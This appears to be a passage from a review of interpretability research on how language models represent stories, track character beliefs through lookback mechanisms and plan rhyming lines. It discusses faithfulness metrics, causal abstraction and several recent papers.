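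One candidate is prediction loss, which can be computed for any text without a judge. It measures how well the model, or the circuit, predicts each token of a finished story. But most tokens have little to do with the plot. Suppose a 500-token story has 20 tokens that depend on earlier events, such as "potion" or "retired", and the average loss is 2.0 for the full model and 7.0 for the empty circuit. A circuit that fails to track the plot has a loss 1.0 higher than the model's on each of those 20 tokens and matches the model everywhere else. Its average loss is 2.04, so its faithfulness is 4.96/5, or 0.99. Loss also measures how well a model follows an existing story, which is different from making one up.

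Another candidate, Liu and colleagues' narrativity score, does apply to stories that the model writes itself, and a missing plot should lower it. But it measures how strongly a text reads as a story, regardless of which story it tells. Suppose the full model scores 4.2 on average, the circuit 4.1 and the empty circuit 1.0. The faithfulness is then 0.97, even if the model writes about teachers who retire and the circuit writes about teachers who fight dragons. The score would also not show when a circuit produces equally vivid characters by a different mechanism from the full model's.

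Researchers could instead sort the events in a large batch of stories into types, such as quarrels, journeys and reconciliations, and compare the proportions of each type. This would reveal the dragons at once, but it would ignore the order of events. A story in which the knights lose, receive a potion and then win contains the same events as one in which they win, receive a potion and then lose. Researchers would also have to decide how to turn the proportions into one number. The empty circuit presumably writes gibberish, with no events to count, so the formula would have no baseline.

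Averaging the three measures would hide these problems, since a circuit that produced perfect grammar and no plot would still score fairly well. Measuring the choice between "potion" and "map" would give a well-behaved $m$, but only for one word of the story.

The comparison text also affects the result. Suppose researchers study the prompt "Write a story about a teacher". If they replace components' activations with those from "Write an explanation about a teacher", they will find the components that make the text a story. If they use "Write a story about a dragon" instead, they will find the components that make it about a teacher. Both comparisons are legitimate, and the circuits they identify could have little in common.

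### Matching an algorithm to a network

Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model it came from. Researchers who have a procedure in mind, such as "find the name that hasn't been repeated", need a way to check the procedure itself against the network. The formal version of this check is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the procedure and the network as causal models, in which some variables determine others. The procedure is a correct high-level account if

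$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every relevant intervention $i$. $L$ is the network, $H$ is the procedure, $\tau$ translates the network's state into the procedure's terms, and $\omega$ translates the intervention in the same way. In other words, a researcher can change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change first and run the procedure. Both routes should lead to the same place.

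For example, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a procedure for the name task with one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person introduced. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the giver is the second, so the procedure outputs the first name, "Juana". If a researcher changes the variable to "first", the procedure outputs "Kristi". The researcher then makes the matching change in the network by copying in the relevant activations from a sentence in which the first person is the giver. If the network also switches to "Kristi", its output matches the procedure's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the outputs match. A score of 100% means that they matched on every swap the researcher tried.

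This would also properly test the two accounts of how ChatGPT retells a story. Someone would first have to write each account as a procedure with definite variables, such as whether the knights have already lost, and nobody has done this for either one. Each procedure would then predict what happens when someone changes those variables.

The hard part is translating the steps of a procedure into parts of a network. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both. One obvious procedure checks each pair and compares the results. Researchers failed to match each check to its own set of neurons, but succeeded after rotating the activations, which means replacing the neurons with weighted combinations of them. The network therefore follows the procedure only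 if combinations of neurons may count as parts. Geiger and colleagues conclude that whether a system carries out a procedure depends on which translations we allow.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small job

Two papers from 2025 show how much can go wrong with these tests. For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network could, for instance, check that at least one input is on but not both, or it could check for "first on, second off" and for the reverse. The network was small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit and see which method it used.

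Eighty-five circuits in the network gave the right answer every time when run alone. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as logical steps, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. A search in the other direction started with two procedures and looked for them in the network. It found both, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 different arrangements. No network had only one explanation, and the median number found from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

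The second search, which starts with the procedures, matters for top-down analysis because Benzon recommends roughly the same approach. It left Méloux and colleagues with fewer explanations, but still far too many. Researchers with a good description of how stories work could still find that it matches several places in the model, or that a rival description fits too.

Finding several circuits for one behavior is less worrying than it sounds. If two parts of a network can each produce the behavior alone, both circuits may be real, and a complete account would include both. Running a circuit alone shows that it is sufficient, but not that the network relies on it. Redundancy doesn't explain, however, why a single circuit has hundreds of interpretations.

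Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies themselves. A pragmatist can say that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists can describe a pendulum in Lagrange's terms or in Hamilton's. The two descriptions posit different underlying entities but predict exactly the same motion, and this bothers few physicists. The example is also a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument from successful prediction, which would support both descriptions equally.

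The pragmatic reply works better for the tiny network than for a language model. The tiny network's two inputs are each either on or off, which gives only four combinations, so accounts that agree on all four can differ in little else. Nobody can test a language model on every prompt, so two accounts of how it writes endings could agree on a thousand stories and differ on the next. If the question is whether a model is scheming, that next case may be the one that matters. But the difference would at least give researchers a way to find out which account was wrong.

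Stricter tests are another option. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it used one extra neuron. Méloux and colleagues think it would help to require an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for each part it leaves out. They also suggest checking explanations against several criteria at once.

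The problem may also shrink in real models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as tasks were added, up to about four, and language models have many things to learn. Yet part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found under different but defensible choices of analysis were not functionally interchangeable. But it also cites research by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, so a different circuit doesn't always mean a different mechanism.

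### When any procedure fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues found a more basic problem with the translation. Researchers usually allow only linear translations, such as the rotation in the task with two pairs, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that if any translation is allowed, any procedure matches any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that can produce it.

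If an activation still contains the whole prompt, a complicated enough translation can carry out the whole procedure in place of the network. It can recover the prompt, work out what the procedure would do, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer.

This has also happened in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible translations between the name procedure and Pythia language models, and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights, which could not do the task. Someone could probably use the same method to find Benzon's five segments in an untrained network, as well as something unrelated to stories, such as the steps of a recipe.

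Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that if any mapping between physical and computational states counts, it is trivial to say that a physical system carries out a computation. Geiger and colleagues reply by restricting the mapping. A rotation was enough for their network, and they knew of no language model trained on ordinary text that stored a causal variable in a way linear methods could not find. Sutter and colleagues read the evidence differently and think that models do encode some concepts non-linearly. If so, researchers who use only linear mappings will miss those concepts, though allowing non-linear mappings may lead them to find things that aren't there.

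Research on the board game Othello is a reason to try simple methods first. Millière and Buckner describe a model trained on lists of moves, which at first seemed to store the position of the pieces non-linearly. Later researchers found that a linear method worked well if they tested whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white, as the first group had done. Researchers could easily test for the wrong variable in stories too, because nobody knows whether the model distinguishes heroes from villains or makes some other division that happens to overlap with it.

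In the Pythia experiments, linear translations also gave more plausible results. The largest model began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps, and the linear translation's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's ability, while the most flexible translation was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear view, but that they can't justify the preference formally. Even the linear translation sometimes did better than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

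The most useful check may be whether a translation works on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible translation on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The translation had apparently been fitted to particular names, such as Juana and Kristi, without capturing how the model chooses between two people. Researchers who thought they had found "the knights have already lost" inside a model could likewise train the translation on stories about dragons and test it on stories about the giant chocolate milkshake and the volcano. They could then repeat the procedure on a network that has never been trained on stories.

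## Story properties found inside models

Liu and colleagues looked for parts of a model that are more active when a text is more like a story, removed those parts, and examined what the model then wrote. They did this without first writing down a procedure for storytelling. They know of no earlier work that used mechanistic interpretability to study storytelling. Their results show which parts matter but not how the parts work together. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, had already traced a mechanism in much more detail, but for the narrower task of answering a question about what a character in a very short story believes.

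### Finding the parts that respond to stories

Liu and colleagues measure narrativity by averaging three ratings, which Andrew Piper and Sunyam Bagga based on the theory of David Herman, a narrative theorist who treats stories as a way of making sense of experience. Agency is high when one or two characters appear throughout the passage and experience what happens in it. Event sequencing is high when a reader could easily put "then" between the sentences. World building is high when the reader can imagine being in the setting, and a fairy-tale kingdom can score well with almost no description.

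The texts came from NarraDetect, Piper and Bagga's collection of five-sentence passages from 18 genres. Fables average about 4.5 for narrativity and legal texts about 1.4. Human annotators rated 394 of the passages. Liu and colleagues had other language models rate another 13,530. They used these model-rated passages to select the parts and saved the human-rated ones for a later check.

They averaged the activity of every attention head, neuron and SAE feature in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B over all tokens of each passage. They kept the parts whose average had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. They then removed these parts and measured how much the model's loss rose on each human-rated passage. If the parts matter especially for stories, the loss should rise more on more story-like passages. The table shows how many parts they selected and, in brackets, the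 correlation between the rise in loss and narrativity.

| Model | Attention heads | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2 (−0.01) | 2,534 (0.84) | 695 (0.83) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 (0.13) | 3,470 (0.65) | 2,529 (0.86) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 (0.27) | 4,157 (0.65) | 1,211 (0.84) |

When the researchers removed the same number of random parts, the correlation stayed between −0.06 and 0.07. The selected heads had weak effects, and none in GPT-2 small. The selection rule may be at fault, because a head that carries information about a quarrel from one paragraph of a story to the next could be just as active in a contract, where it carries information about a defined term.

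The high correlations for features are less impressive than they look. To remove a set $S$ of features, the researchers subtract their contributions from the activation at each token:

$$x' = x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $z_j$ is how active it is. Liu and colleagues had selected features with higher $z_j$ on story-like texts, so the subtraction removes more from those texts. If the model uses these features at all, its loss should rise most on stories, whatever the features represent. Random features are a weak control for this, because a sparse autoencoder leaves most of its features at zero on any given token. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their random sets matched the selected ones in number but not in layer or in the size of their contributions.

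Many of the selected features seem to respond to punctuation. One Gemma feature, labelled "punctuation and sentence endings", has a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity, far above the threshold. Sentence length could explain this. A feature that is 1 on every full stop and 0 elsewhere would average 0.1 in a fable with ten-token sentences and 0.025 in a statute with forty-token sentences, so it would look like a story feature without responding to anything in the plot. But a label only describes where a feature is active. The end of a sentence would be a sensible place for a model to store what has just happened, and the Gemma feature might do that too. Because Liu and colleagues removed features in large groups, they can't tell how much of the effect came from the punctuation features.

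Genre could also explain why these features correlate with narrativity. Within a single genre, the typical selected feature's correlation with narrativity is below 0.3. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since nearly all fables score high and leave little variation to explain. In historical writing, which varies more, the typical correlation is between 0.42 and 0.45. The features therefore do more than distinguish genres, but differences between genres helped many of them reach the threshold.

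### Stories written without the features

The texts the models wrote are better evidence. Llama's stories normally average 4.05 for agency, 3.27 for event sequencing and 3.28 for world building, while its explanations of the same topics average 1.78, 1.49 and 1.96. After the researchers removed all 1,211 features, the averages over stories and explanations together fell by 1.53, 1.20 and 1.03. Removing 1,211 random features lowered each average by about 0.1 or less. Removing the selected neurons had a smaller effect than removing the features, and removing the selected heads had little more effect than removing random ones.

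Two language models gave these scores, so three of the paper's authors also compared 90 pairs of Llama's texts without knowing which was which. In 78 pairs, the majority thought the text written with random features removed was more like a story than the one written with the selected features removed.

Liu and colleagues also grouped the features by the rating each correlated with most strongly, then removed one group at a time. One example was a request for a story about repairing a bicycle. The intact model wrote about a cyclist who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. Without the agency features, it wrote the opening of a repair guide. Without the event features, it introduced a boy called John who has a flat tyre, can't ride his bicycle, and wants to ride it and go to the park, but nothing else happens to him. Without the world-building features, the story was about as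 good as before.

On average, though, removing Llama's agency features lowered event sequencing by 2.02 points, more than the 1.59 points lost by removing the event features. Removing the world-building features lowered world building by only 0.44 points and event sequencing by 0.64, so this group had no special effect on the property it was supposed to represent. Liu and colleagues tentatively conclude that characters are central to how these models represent stories. However, the ratings rise and fall together, and many features could easily have ended up in a different group. For example, all three groups contain features whose labels describe sentence-ending punctuation.

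Removing features also damaged the writing in general. Llama sometimes didn't produce a story, replying instead with lines such as "I don't know what to write about a disappearance." When the researchers excluded every prompt that had led to a very short or highly repetitive text, only 166 of 900 remained. Agency still fell by 1.38 points on those, so broken text doesn't explain the whole result. Some of the exclusions were due to the limits of the models, which are small and not trained as chatbots. For example, when asked for a story about metamorphosis, the intact Llama wrote that it was a caterpillar, then a butterfly, then a caterpillar again.

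### Choosing endings and making things up

If the features help a model follow stories, removing them should also make it worse at choosing how a story ends. On a test with four-sentence stories and two possible endings, removing them lowered Llama's accuracy in English from 85.0% to 77.9%, while removing random features lowered it by 0.7 points. Gemma's accuracy fell by 11.6 points from 82.7%. Gemma also did worse in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, although Liu and colleagues had selected the features using English texts. In those languages, removing the features did not clearly hurt Llama more than removing random ones. Compared with random removal, both models also did slightly worse on questions about personal blog posts, but not on elementary science questions.

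Llama kept most of its ability to choose endings, since its accuracy was 77.9% and guessing would give 50%. Something outside the 1,211 features must provide much of that ability or compensate for their loss.

The researchers also tested an idea from Sui and colleagues, who argued that a model's false statements are a kind of storytelling that fills gaps. If so, removing a model's story features should make it favor true answers more often. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose by 2.8 points in Gemma and 2.5 in Llama relative to random removal. On FaithDial, which compares faithful and invented replies in a conversation, Gemma got 2.0 points worse. A third test showed almost no change. The tests only measured which of several fixed answers a model rated as more probable, so they are limited evidence about what it makes up when it writes freely.

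### What 1,211 features explain

The 1,211 features are roughly 0.1% of the about one million in Llama's sparse autoencoders, yet they strongly influence whether a request for a story produces one. Someone who knew about these features could predict that removing the agency group would turn the bicycle story into a repair guide. The features are also useful by the pragmatic standard, because a developer could already use them to make a model's writing less like a story.

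The features would not help anyone predict that the cyclist hits a pothole, because many of them would probably be active in any story. To predict it, researchers would need to know which features differ between stories, what activates them and how they affect the next sentence. Liu and colleagues identified features without tracing the connections between them, so they have not yet found a circuit. They tested whether the features are necessary for story-like text, but not whether they are sufficient to produce it. Steering could test that, and the researchers mention it as future work.

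In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) looked for features with more specific roles. They work at Pageshift Entertainment, a company that trained a model on about 6,000 public-domain books to write a detailed plan and then the book itself. A language model read 3,600 of the trained model's outputs and proposed 1,632 labels for recurring patterns. The researchers searched for features that were active where each pattern appeared, then chose a point in the text and two possible next tokens, one that fitted the pattern and one that didn't. A feature passed if adding its direction favoured the token that fitted. This is a clear causal test of a specific claim, but it covers only one token at a time.

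Zierstek and colleagues also measured where the model's attention went while it wrote. About half stayed within the current chapter and the rest went to earlier material, mainly the plan. Attention to the plan's section on the rules of the world rose sharply in a passage about rival factions. Yet the chapters often departed from their plans. The first chapter scored 73.1% for agreement with the plan and the last one tested scored 50.8%, so attention to a plan is poor evidence that the model is following it.

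### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

A text can score well for narrativity and still contradict itself. Most research with probes has studied single sentences, according to *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026), but a contradiction in a story can involve sentences far apart. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) used 25 pairs of stories, most written by psychologists for experiments on human readers. The stories in a pair differ only in an early passage. For example, Mary is a strict vegetarian in one version but not in the other, and she later orders a cheeseburger in both.

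The researchers trained probes to tell the two versions apart from a model's activations. At the end of the cheeseburger sentence, the best probe for Llama-3.1-8B was right 85% of the time. By the end of the story, its accuracy had fallen to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The model's own judgements were worse. When asked to rate coherence from 1 to 7, it gave the coherent stories an average of 6.26 and the contradictory ones 6.03. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B separated them more clearly, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61.

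The models may detect the contradiction and then lose that information. De Langis and colleagues note that it may instead remain at the cheeseburger sentence, where attention could still retrieve it, without passing to later tokens. A probe on the last token would then miss it. Even so, the models would have failed to retrieve it when they needed it to answer a question about coherence.

The probes may also have detected surprise. A vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger is surprising as well as inconsistent, and good stories are full of surprises. Separating the two would require stories in which something unlikely happens for a good reason, such as Mary ordering the cheeseburger for her dog. The experiment had no such stories, and nobody removed the information the probes detected to see whether the models used it.

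Probes did better when an event clashed with its setting, as when Tim wears faded jeans to a formal restaurant, than when it clashed with a character's traits. Human readers showed no such difference in how long they spent on the sentence, though the original reading study was not designed to test this. de Langis and colleagues suspect that the models rely more on general knowledge of restaurants than on what the story has said about a character. If they are right, this is a problem for fiction, where a character's habits may exist only in the story.

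### How a model tracks what Bob believes

Prakash and colleagues used even simpler stories. In one, Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The researchers then ask the model what Carla believes one of the containers holds. The correct answer is "coffee" for the cup and "unknown" for the bottle. Psychologists use similar but harder stories to test whether children understand that people can have false beliefs.

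Inside Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the researchers found evidence for this procedure:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink. The researchers call these markers ordering IDs.
2. Attention copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the position of "beer", and those of Carla and the cup to the position of "coffee".
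3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their IDs move to the last token of the prompt. Attention then finds the drink that has matching IDs and brings back its own ID, "second drink".
4. Attention uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee", which becomes the answer.

The researchers call each of the two retrievals a lookback. The model leaves information at an earlier token, together with an address, and a later token holds a matching pointer. The weight that an attention head at position $t$ gives to an earlier position $s$ is

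$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{(W_Q r_t) \cdot (W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $r_t$ and $r_s$ are the activations at the two positions, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices the head has learned, and $d_k$ is the length of the vectors they produce. The weight is large when the pointer in $r_t$ matches the address in $r_s$. This arrangement suits a model that reads a story before it reaches the question, because it can't tell in advance which drink will matter.

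In the experiment that provides the best evidence, the researchers wrote a second story in which Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea. They ran the model on both stories and copied the activation at the last token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. From layer 56 onwards, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as it would if the copied activation already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed to "beer", which nobody in either story thinks the cup contains. This result makes sense only if the copied activation meant "first drink", which is tea in the second story and beer in the first.

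Other swaps tested the earlier steps. When the researchers exchanged the IDs at the characters and containers but kept the activations at the drinks fixed, the model chose the wrong drink. When they let those activations update too, the answer mostly stayed the same, because the pointer and the address had changed together. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories. The main experiments worked when the researchers swapped the whole activation at a token. Those swaps used no trained translation, so they avoid the problem that Sutter and colleagues found with flexible translations.

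The stories can also state that Bob can see what Carla does. The model then seems to create another marker at that sentence and use it to give Bob access to what Carla knows. Between layers 24 and 31, changing the model's activations at only the sentence or only the question had no effect on the answer, but changing both did. This fits a lookback, which needs a pointer and an address that match. The researchers are less sure what the model retrieves, but suspect it is Carla's ID.

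### Larger casts and other kinds of belief

This account comes much closer than the story features to the kind of explanation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for. It has definite steps, each in a known range of layers, and it predicted results that the model's behaviour alone would not have suggested. Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. They also found preliminary evidence for it in BigToM, a collection of more varied stories, although the model stored the information in different directions there. A direction that encodes "first drink" in the restaurant stories therefore can't be assumed to encode it in other stories.

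The researchers used only stories that the model got right, so their account may explain the model's successes better than its mistakes, as happened with the name circuit. None of the three models could reliably answer questions about three-character stories when some characters could see others. The mechanism may also be absent from weaker models. Llama-3.1-8B, in which Liu and colleagues found their 1,211 features, correctly answered 45% of the questions about two-character stories, and 29% when the characters could see each other.

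*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested what happens when a text contains many more people. Each prompt was a list such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question such as "Who loves pie?" A model that relies on order would work out that pie is in the second group and return the person in that group. With 20 groups in the list, this method explained the answer well for the first and last groups, but only about 20% of the time for those in the middle. The signal for position was blurred and often pointed to a neighbouring group.

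The models also used two sharper signals. One looks for the group that contains the word "pie", and the other points directly to "Ann". Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three into a formula for the score $Y_i$ of the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

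The first term is a bell curve around the position $i_P$ that is wider in the middle of the list. The second adds to the score of the group that contains the word ($i_L$), and the third adds to the score of the group that the direct pointer picks out ($i_R$). The formula's predictions for one model scored 0.95 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Predictions from an exact position alone scored 0.44, which was worse than treating all groups as equally likely.

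With up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the signal from the exact word weakened, and the signal for position almost disappeared in the first half of the text, except for the first group. A detective novel with 20 suspects presents both problems, because it has many characters and long gaps between their appearances. The Bob and Carla mechanism may still be part of how a model follows such a novel, but it can't be the whole explanation.

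The mechanism may also have little to do with minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied false-belief stories mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models with lookbacks. They found attention heads in the middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and later heads that retrieve the answer. They also used tasks about outdated photographs and tasks without natural language. They conclude that the model relies partly on general machinery for such mismatches, though it may also have machinery specific to beliefs. General machinery could help a model tell stories, since a plot can depend on an old map or a forged letter as well as on a false belief.

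### Swapping a trait in a story

In all these experiments on belief, a model answers questions about a finished story. A harder experiment would be to change something about a character inside the model and see how the new story develops. Pr(Ai)2R Group's *Evaluating and Understanding Generative LLMs*, an account of an unpublished project, describes one that Amir Zur planned. The model would get one prompt for a story about Lily, who is fast, and another for a story about Tom, who is strong. If Zur could find where the model stored "fast" and copy it into the model while it wrote Tom's story, Tom should solve his problem by being fast.

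The plan required pairs of stories that differed only in the trait, and Zur never got a good set. When told that Tom was strong, ChatGPT kept repeating it, and checking every story for consistency took too much work. It was also unclear what should stay the same, because a different trait can reasonably change the side characters or even whether the hero succeeds, just as Prince William's laziness led to the addition of a potion. These details might also depend on the random choice of tokens instead of being determined in advance.

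Zur turned to restaurant reviews, for which other researchers had already collected pairs that differed in only one opinion, such as that of the service. He trained a small model to write a new review with the same opinions as an example, and it succeeded about 60% of the time. Swapping the activations he had identified produced the intended opinion of the service in 40% of cases. He found this encouraging and still hoped to return to the stories.

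## Whether models plan what they write

Zur's difficulty in telling what the model had planned arises with any story that seems well made. Suppose a teacher gets a letter from the pension office in the second paragraph and retires in the last. The model might already have represented the retirement when it introduced the letter, and included the letter to prepare for it. But it might also have produced the same text by introducing the letter because one fitted at that point, then ending with the retirement because of the letter.

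Researchers call the first case latent planning if the model never wrote out an outline. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for it. The first is forward planning, in which the model has an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it to write that word or idea. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. In the example, something inside the model would have to represent retirement by the second paragraph and cause the model to write both the letter and the ending.

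The alternative is improvisation, where the model chooses each word only as it writes it. An improvising model can still be very predictable. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many later numbers from its activations, but counting in twos takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen also give the example of "The capital of Texas is Austin". The activations at "Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" anyway, so it didn't choose that word to lead up to "Austin".

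This rules out some earlier evidence about stories. Dong and colleagues asked models for stories and used probes on the prompt to predict properties of the stories, such as the choice of character, before the models wrote them. Hanna and Ameisen object that Dong's group treated a successful probe as proof of planning.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

Most of the research uses rhyming couplets because the last word of the second line has to rhyme, while the words before it are fairly free. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing one token, and followed it back from "rabbit" to the newline character at the end of the first line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active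 there, before the model had written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The last word changed, and so did the words leading up to it, since a comparison with "like" suits a rabbit better than a habit. The example therefore passes both tests. They also tried suppressing both candidate words and adding a feature for "green" at each position in the prompt, and this affected the ending only when they did it at the newline.

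The researchers repeated the injection on a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that a feature at the newline can control how a line ends. It is weaker evidence about how often Claude plans without intervention, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some of these features, or Claude may sometimes choose the ending without planning it ahead.

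### The same couplet in a smaller model

Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, finishes the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, checked whether it had planned this. They looked for features that raise the score of a word later in the text, subtracted each group of these features at an early position, and let the model continue writing. They counted a case as planning if the next token changed, at least one word in between changed, and the later word disappeared. They counted it as improvisation if the features mattered only immediately before the later word.

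No features in the couplet passed the test. One group of features responded to sounds such as "et" and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The two groups seem to have combined at the last moment to produce "habit", which fits both the rhyme and the idea of compulsion.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which meant writing the number 1 inside a short formula. Eight tokens earlier, while the model was choosing a comma, features for "1" were active. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the formula, and failed the task. They could classify 24 of the 60 tasks, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, but found no clear rule for when the model would plan and when it would improvise.

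Many of the other cases were ambiguous. Sometimes the later word was already in the prompt, so the model might only have been attending to it, and sometimes the steering produced nonsense. Even with these cases excluded, the method requires the intermediate words to change but doesn't check that the original ones prepared for the later word. Steering that was strong enough to make the model write a different but fluent continuation could therefore look like the removal of a plan.

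### Rhymes in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) came to a much more positive conclusion in *What's the Plan?*. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using simpler methods than Anthropic's, which outsiders could not reproduce. For each of ten rhyme families, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines ending in that rhyme. They then used the difference between two families' averages to steer the model at a single token near the end of the first line.

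In one example, the first line ends with "a bird's wing", and Gemma2 9B continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two continuations differ from the third word onward, well before the final word.

To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. If the model had written the second line to lead to a particular rhyme word, it should be able to supply that word again without the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance. The researchers concluded that implicit planning, their name for latent planning, is universal and present in models with as few as a billion parameters.

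Subject matter could explain part of this. A line that ends in "night" will often lead to a second line about darkness, and a line about darkness is fairly likely to end in "light" even if the model didn't plan it. Maar and colleagues estimated the chance rate from how often the model produced words from the other rhyme families, and that estimate doesn't correct for this effect.

Steering at the last word of the first line affected every model, but steering at the newline strongly affected only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Steering at the last word can work without any plan, because that word determines the rhyme. If a researcher makes the activations at "wing" resemble those at "night", a model that improvises can attend to those activations when it reaches the end of the second line and write "light".

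### An accountant, but no plan for the couplet

Hanna and Ameisen first tested whether models plan one word ahead. They gave five Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to take account of a word it has not yet written. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time.

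In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated features that favour "an". Removing the "accountant" features made the model worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them in examples that the models had got wrong helped a great deal. To test whether these features favoured "an" directly, because the two words often go together, the researchers strengthened them while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of the influence passed through the intermediate features, as one would expect if the model were working back from the noun to the article.

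In the couplets, by contrast, the larger models wrote most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near its end, features for the approaching line ending became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line. This carried the rhyme sound into the second line, and the model then picked a word to match. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That rate should be judged against the best model's rhyme rate without this change, which was only about 60%.

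To test backward planning, they took the original second line and the one written under steering, and removed the last word of each. They then had the model finish both lines while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both, so although steering had changed the middle of the line, the new words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, but the two studies used different prompts. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt, so the model could still look up the rhyme whatever the rest of the second line contained. That could hide a small benefit from well-chosen words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive, but subject matter could also affect their results. The Qwen models may well lean slightly towards a rhyme as they write, but the evidence for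 a plan that organises the whole line is weak.

Hanna and Ameisen also found more specific features, including one that made the word "night" more likely and became active just before the model wrote "in the night". They used features of this kind to steer models that were continuing very simple children's stories. The models often produced the intended word, and sometimes built a phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". These phrases were more common in larger models, but they were a very small part of a story, appeared in few of the outputs, and depended on the strength of the steering.

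### Where the rhyme can be read and where it acts

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models use the rhyme information that a probe can read at the newline. They first trained probes on three model families.

Probes at the newline, about eight tokens before the rhyme, predicted the rhyming word far better than probes at the next few positions. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each word is. The newline signal also grew stronger in larger models, which makes it look very much like a plan.

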